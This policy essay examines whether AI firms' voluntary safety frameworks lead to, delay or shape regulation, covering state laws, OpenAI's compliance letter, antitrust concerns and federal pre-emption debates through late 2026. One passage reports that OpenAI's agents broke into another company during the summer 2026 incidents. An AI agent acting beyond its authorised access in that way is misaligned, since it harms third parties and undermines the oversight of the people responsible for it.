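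Even a well-staffed regulator would struggle to keep pace with AI development. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, so an inspector can spend a career learning how they fail. Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years to certify. If an AI developer were evaluated at the interval GAO reported for INPO's evaluations, it could release several generations of models between evaluations.

The FDA's proposal to monitor companies' performance continuously suggests a partial remedy. Officials could react to a change in defects or complaints without waiting for the next application. AI regulators could similarly ask for continuous reports of incident counts and monitoring results. They would also have to keep changing what they asked for, because a new model may have a dangerous ability that existing indicators don't measure.

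## Whether voluntary protocols lead to regulation or delay it

AI regulators can demand incident counts and monitoring results only if a legislature gives them the power. Some people regard companies' voluntary protocols as prototypes for such legislation, while others think the protocols let governments delay it. Competition officials and smaller developers often suspect that leading companies want safety rules because the rules will burden their rivals.

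### The case for protocols as prototypes

In late 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* said the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was meant as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Writing a protocol forces a company to hire security staff, specify the dangers it fears and learn which safeguards are workable for a business that has to compete, and legislators can then require what worked.

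Anthropic admitted that publication alone would not be enough, because companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It also wanted the law to encourage effective protocols, but had not settled how. It suggested that officials could list the dangers every protocol must address, set standards for the protocols, or compare them and press companies with weaker ones to improve. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months.

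A year earlier, Paul Christiano (2023), a researcher who had helped refine the idea of such policies, made a similar case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He expected voluntary policies to give officials information about existing practice, build the procedures that regulation would need, and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He did not expect every developer to adopt one, or anyone to oversee them adequately. He wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He based his confidence that they would not partly on an impression from talking to people with more policy experience. He had also mostly seen the policies proposed where the likely alternative was to do less.

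Holden Karnofsky generalised the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company commits that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards will be in place, even if that means a delay. A government can later turn the commitment into a requirement.

### The case that they are substitutes

Some readers of Christiano's post were unconvinced. One called the policies "safety-washing", meaning they create an impression of safety without the substance. This reader objected that companies had ignored more established forms of risk management, invented their own, and would now lobby governments to adopt it. If this reader is right, a protocol can delay a law by making it seem less urgent.

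Other people want voluntary promises instead of a regulator. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) praised the White House accord for combining safeguards with open competition and avoiding a central authority in Washington. It argued that officials could hold each company to account with their existing powers. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, responded to the accord by calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

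### The case that leading firms gain from the rules

Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, distrusts regulation for a different reason. In his *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), delivered in Seoul, he argued that powerful firms spend heavily to persuade officials to adopt their own "handcrafted" rules, which look sensible but keep competitors out. He drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Ferguson feared that hasty AI rules would entrench the largest technology companies, and he preferred to punish specific harms after they occurred.

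Ferguson returned to the subject in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive asked for an antitrust waiver. Without naming the company, he said that firms seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology.

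The three claims lead to different expectations:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Laws adopt companies' methods and later go further | Laws stop where company practice stops |
| Substitute | Officials or companies offer a voluntary promise as a reason not to legislate | Legislators act because voluntary promises have fallen short |
| Incumbent advantage | Leading firms back rules that cost smaller rivals more | Rules exempt smaller rivals, or leading firms resist them |

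A law that merely copies current practice may be the first step towards a stricter law, a way to avoid one, or a rule that the leading firms can meet at no extra cost.

### How the published framework became law

Published safety frameworks began with a proposal from METR, and companies adopted them before any law required it. California's SB 1047 would have made them compulsory, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The legislature tried again with SB 53 in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and its final, amended version in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July.

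This history supports the prototype claim fairly well. It also counts against a simple version of the substitute claim, because California's legislature cited the companies' frameworks and gave their uneven reporting as a reason to act. The eighteen months Anthropic had allowed ended in spring 2026. By then California's law was in force and New York's governor had signed that state's law, but Congress had passed nothing.

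However, legislators copied only part of the design. SB 53 omits the pause included in METR's proposal and the Seoul commitments. A developer in California must pause only if its own framework requires it, so the second half of the if-then commitment has become optional.

SB 53 also meets only part of what Anthropic asked for in 2024, though Anthropic endorsed it. The law is fairly simple and requires developers to publish their protocols, but it does little to strengthen weak ones.

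### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Code, the Seoul commitments, and a template that Anthropic had offered to legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and reduce those risks. All except Anthropic's template also call for security measures such as protecting model weights. CSIS found it surprising that the template left these out.

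The texts differ much more on whom and what they cover. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, applies to developers that spend more than $5 million on computing power for a model and more than $100 million on models in a year, so it might cover cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1. The European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the American bills.

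As the demanding bills that CSIS compared gave way to the modest ones that became law, several provisions disappeared:

| Provision | Where it appeared | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to be able to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Absent from the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | SB 1047 and an early RAISE Act | Absent from both states' final laws |
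| Compulsory outside evaluation or audit | SB 1047, an early RAISE Act and SB 53 from July 2025 | Dropped in California and New York, kept in Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | An early RAISE Act | Dropped in New York, kept in California |
| Coverage of cheaper models distilled from larger ones | An early RAISE Act | Dropped |

CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition and to worries that the rules were too prescriptive. It also suggests a "lock-in effect", since the New York bill and a Massachusetts one quickly became more like SB 53 once it had shown what could pass. If so, a modest statute may delay a stricter one more effectively than a voluntary protocol, because legislators can say they have already acted.

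Illinois is an important exception to this pattern. It kept compulsory audits and passed its bill before the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents then revived an idea that had seemed abandoned, and California's November proposals would let officials order a developer to halt a model. The proposals have not become law, but they show that legislation will not necessarily stop at the modest template.

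It is harder to tell whether the protocols shaped the laws. CSIS argues that the texts evolved together, because many of the same people and companies worked on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the same code and co-wrote the expert report that California commissioned after the veto. Most of the state bills take their compute threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order. Legislators might have written something like SB 53 even if fewer companies had published protocols, though they would have had fewer working examples.

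The veto of SB 1047 is also weak evidence that protocols prevented a stricter law. Leading developers had already published their protocols when the legislature passed the bill. Newsom based his veto on the bill's design rather than on companies' promises. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports, gave too little weight to whether companies deployed them in high-risk settings.

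### OpenAI's request for equivalence

A letter that OpenAI sent Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, is much better evidence for the claim that voluntary protocols substitute for regulation. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed a parallel framework such as the European Code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that this would avoid duplication, that federal testers could examine national security risks that a state could not, and that Chinese competitors were unlikely to obey state laws at all.

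The point about testing is sound, since California has no access to classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. But a test by the federal unit CAISI does not replace a state law, because it does not oblige a company to publish a framework, report incidents to California or protect employees who speak up. Lehane also asked, in substance, for recognition when a company "signs onto" a framework or agreement, and did not make that recognition depend on how well the company then performed.

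If California had agreed to the request, companies could have met a legal duty through a voluntary arrangement. Anyone relying on that arrangement would now depend on a federal unit that no longer publishes its findings. The request would also have favoured some companies over others. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the unit at the time, and Meta had just refused to sign the European Code.

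California accepted a much narrower version of the idea. Developers can follow a designated federal standard for reporting incidents, but they must still meet the framework requirement.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In 2023 it called for the licensing of powerful models, as CSIS notes. On 9 September 2026, it supported California's two audit laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

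This later position fits the prototype claim better, but supporting the California laws committed OpenAI to little, because neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The national rules it called for could restrict the company more, though they could also work in its favour if they replaced stricter state rules. OpenAI made the call after a summer in which its agents had broken into another company and state attorneys general had begun to investigate it. A company in that position has reason to want clear rules, whatever it thought of them the year before.

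### Whether the rules burden smaller rivals

Some of the costs of complying with a safety law, such as writing the framework and employing people to keep it up to date, hardly vary with a company's size. If these costs come to $5 million a year, they take up 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.025% for one with $20 billion, a fortyfold difference.

However, California does not require developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue to write a framework, which exempts most of the start-ups that Ferguson worries about. New York legislators also narrowed their bill, dropping the rules that would have covered cheaper models. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to keep exempting smaller developers. All of this is evidence against the idea that the leading firms used these statutes to keep newcomers out, and the industry's resistance to SB 1047 is even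 stronger evidence.

Ferguson himself gave some evidence on the other side. In August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. His remarks can't show that safety rules are harmless to competition, because SB 53 had been in force for less than eight months, but they give no sign yet that the rules have closed the market to competitors.

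His suspicion is more convincing when applied to rules that do not exist yet. The White House accord's signatories wrote that codifying its four layers may make sense. If Congress imposed those layers on every developer, the six companies would already have the internal teams, auditors and board committees that a smaller rival would need to set up. An antitrust waiver that let leading firms agree on the pace of development would be a more direct concern, because it could limit competition even if the safety reasons were sincere.

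### Pre-emption

Congress can pass a law that displaces state law, which is called pre-emption. The effect depends on its form. A moratorium would stop states from regulating without setting federal rules, leaving developers largely to their voluntary protocols. A federal ceiling would set one national rule and forbid states from exceeding it, while a federal floor would set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand.

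People who see voluntary protocols as prototypes for regulation need not oppose federal pre-emption of state law. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that federal law would be the ideal outcome and could pre-empt state law. It saw the states as a backstop in case Congress was too slow. But pre-emption without a strong national rule would confirm the fear that voluntary promises substitute for regulation. If federal law also set a ceiling at the level of current company practice, no state could require companies to do more.

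The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". The order could not repeal a state law by itself.

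The White House soon opposed even limited regulation in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

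Fiefia's proposal required little that the leading developers were not already doing, apart from a child protection plan for popular chatbots. It fits poorly with the prototype claim, because a company practice can be familiar and workable and still fail to become law. It is not clear evidence for the substitute claim either, because the administration's stated concern was the burden of state regulation, and nothing in the reported letter suggests that it thought voluntary protocols were good enough.

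On 20 March the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined duties much like those in the state laws with three years of pre-emption. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the pre-emption, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court.

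The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban would probably have covered California's November proposals for state safety standards and continuous testing. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that made the federal rules a minimum instead, which would let California go ahead provided its rules were more protective.

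Courts would sometimes struggle to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours for a short list of incidents, while the federal law allowed 15 days for a much longer list. A federal floor would therefore lead to some litigation that a federal ceiling would avoid.

### The cost of differing state laws

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that companies need one standard for all fifty states. He told a panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may lead some to withdraw from a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that federal pre-emption of state AI rules would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through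 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those bills cover all kinds of AI, so their number is weak evidence of what safety frameworks cost. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are much alike and apply mainly to very large companies, and a developer can meet much of what all three require with one document. Conflicting rules on age verification or on the definition of an AI product may well justify a national standard for those subjects, but they are a weaker reason to stop Illinois from requiring audits.

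Fiefia, who spoke on the same panel, would leave children's safety, fraud and deepfakes to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Under that division, Congress could reasonably take over safety protocols. He objected to a freeze while the technology changes, remarking that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. A national law that strong would remove much of the disagreement, but it would also be the hardest to pass.

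### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters seem to have wanted action on AI. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on capability thresholds.

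Trahan may now advance her bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Those duties would go beyond SB 53 and be directly relevant to disputes like the one over Anthropic's research threshold.

The president can still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in rules for frontier developers but say the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. States may act before Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill.

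Companies' positions on whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws will also help show what they meant when they asked for national rules. A developer that supports binding federal duties and accepts stricter state laws is treating its protocol as a prototype for regulation. If it supports those duties only if states cannot exceed them, the substitute and incumbent-advantage claims will both look stronger. OpenAI's September request for mandatory rules, as reported, did not make clear whether it wanted states to be able to set stricter ones.
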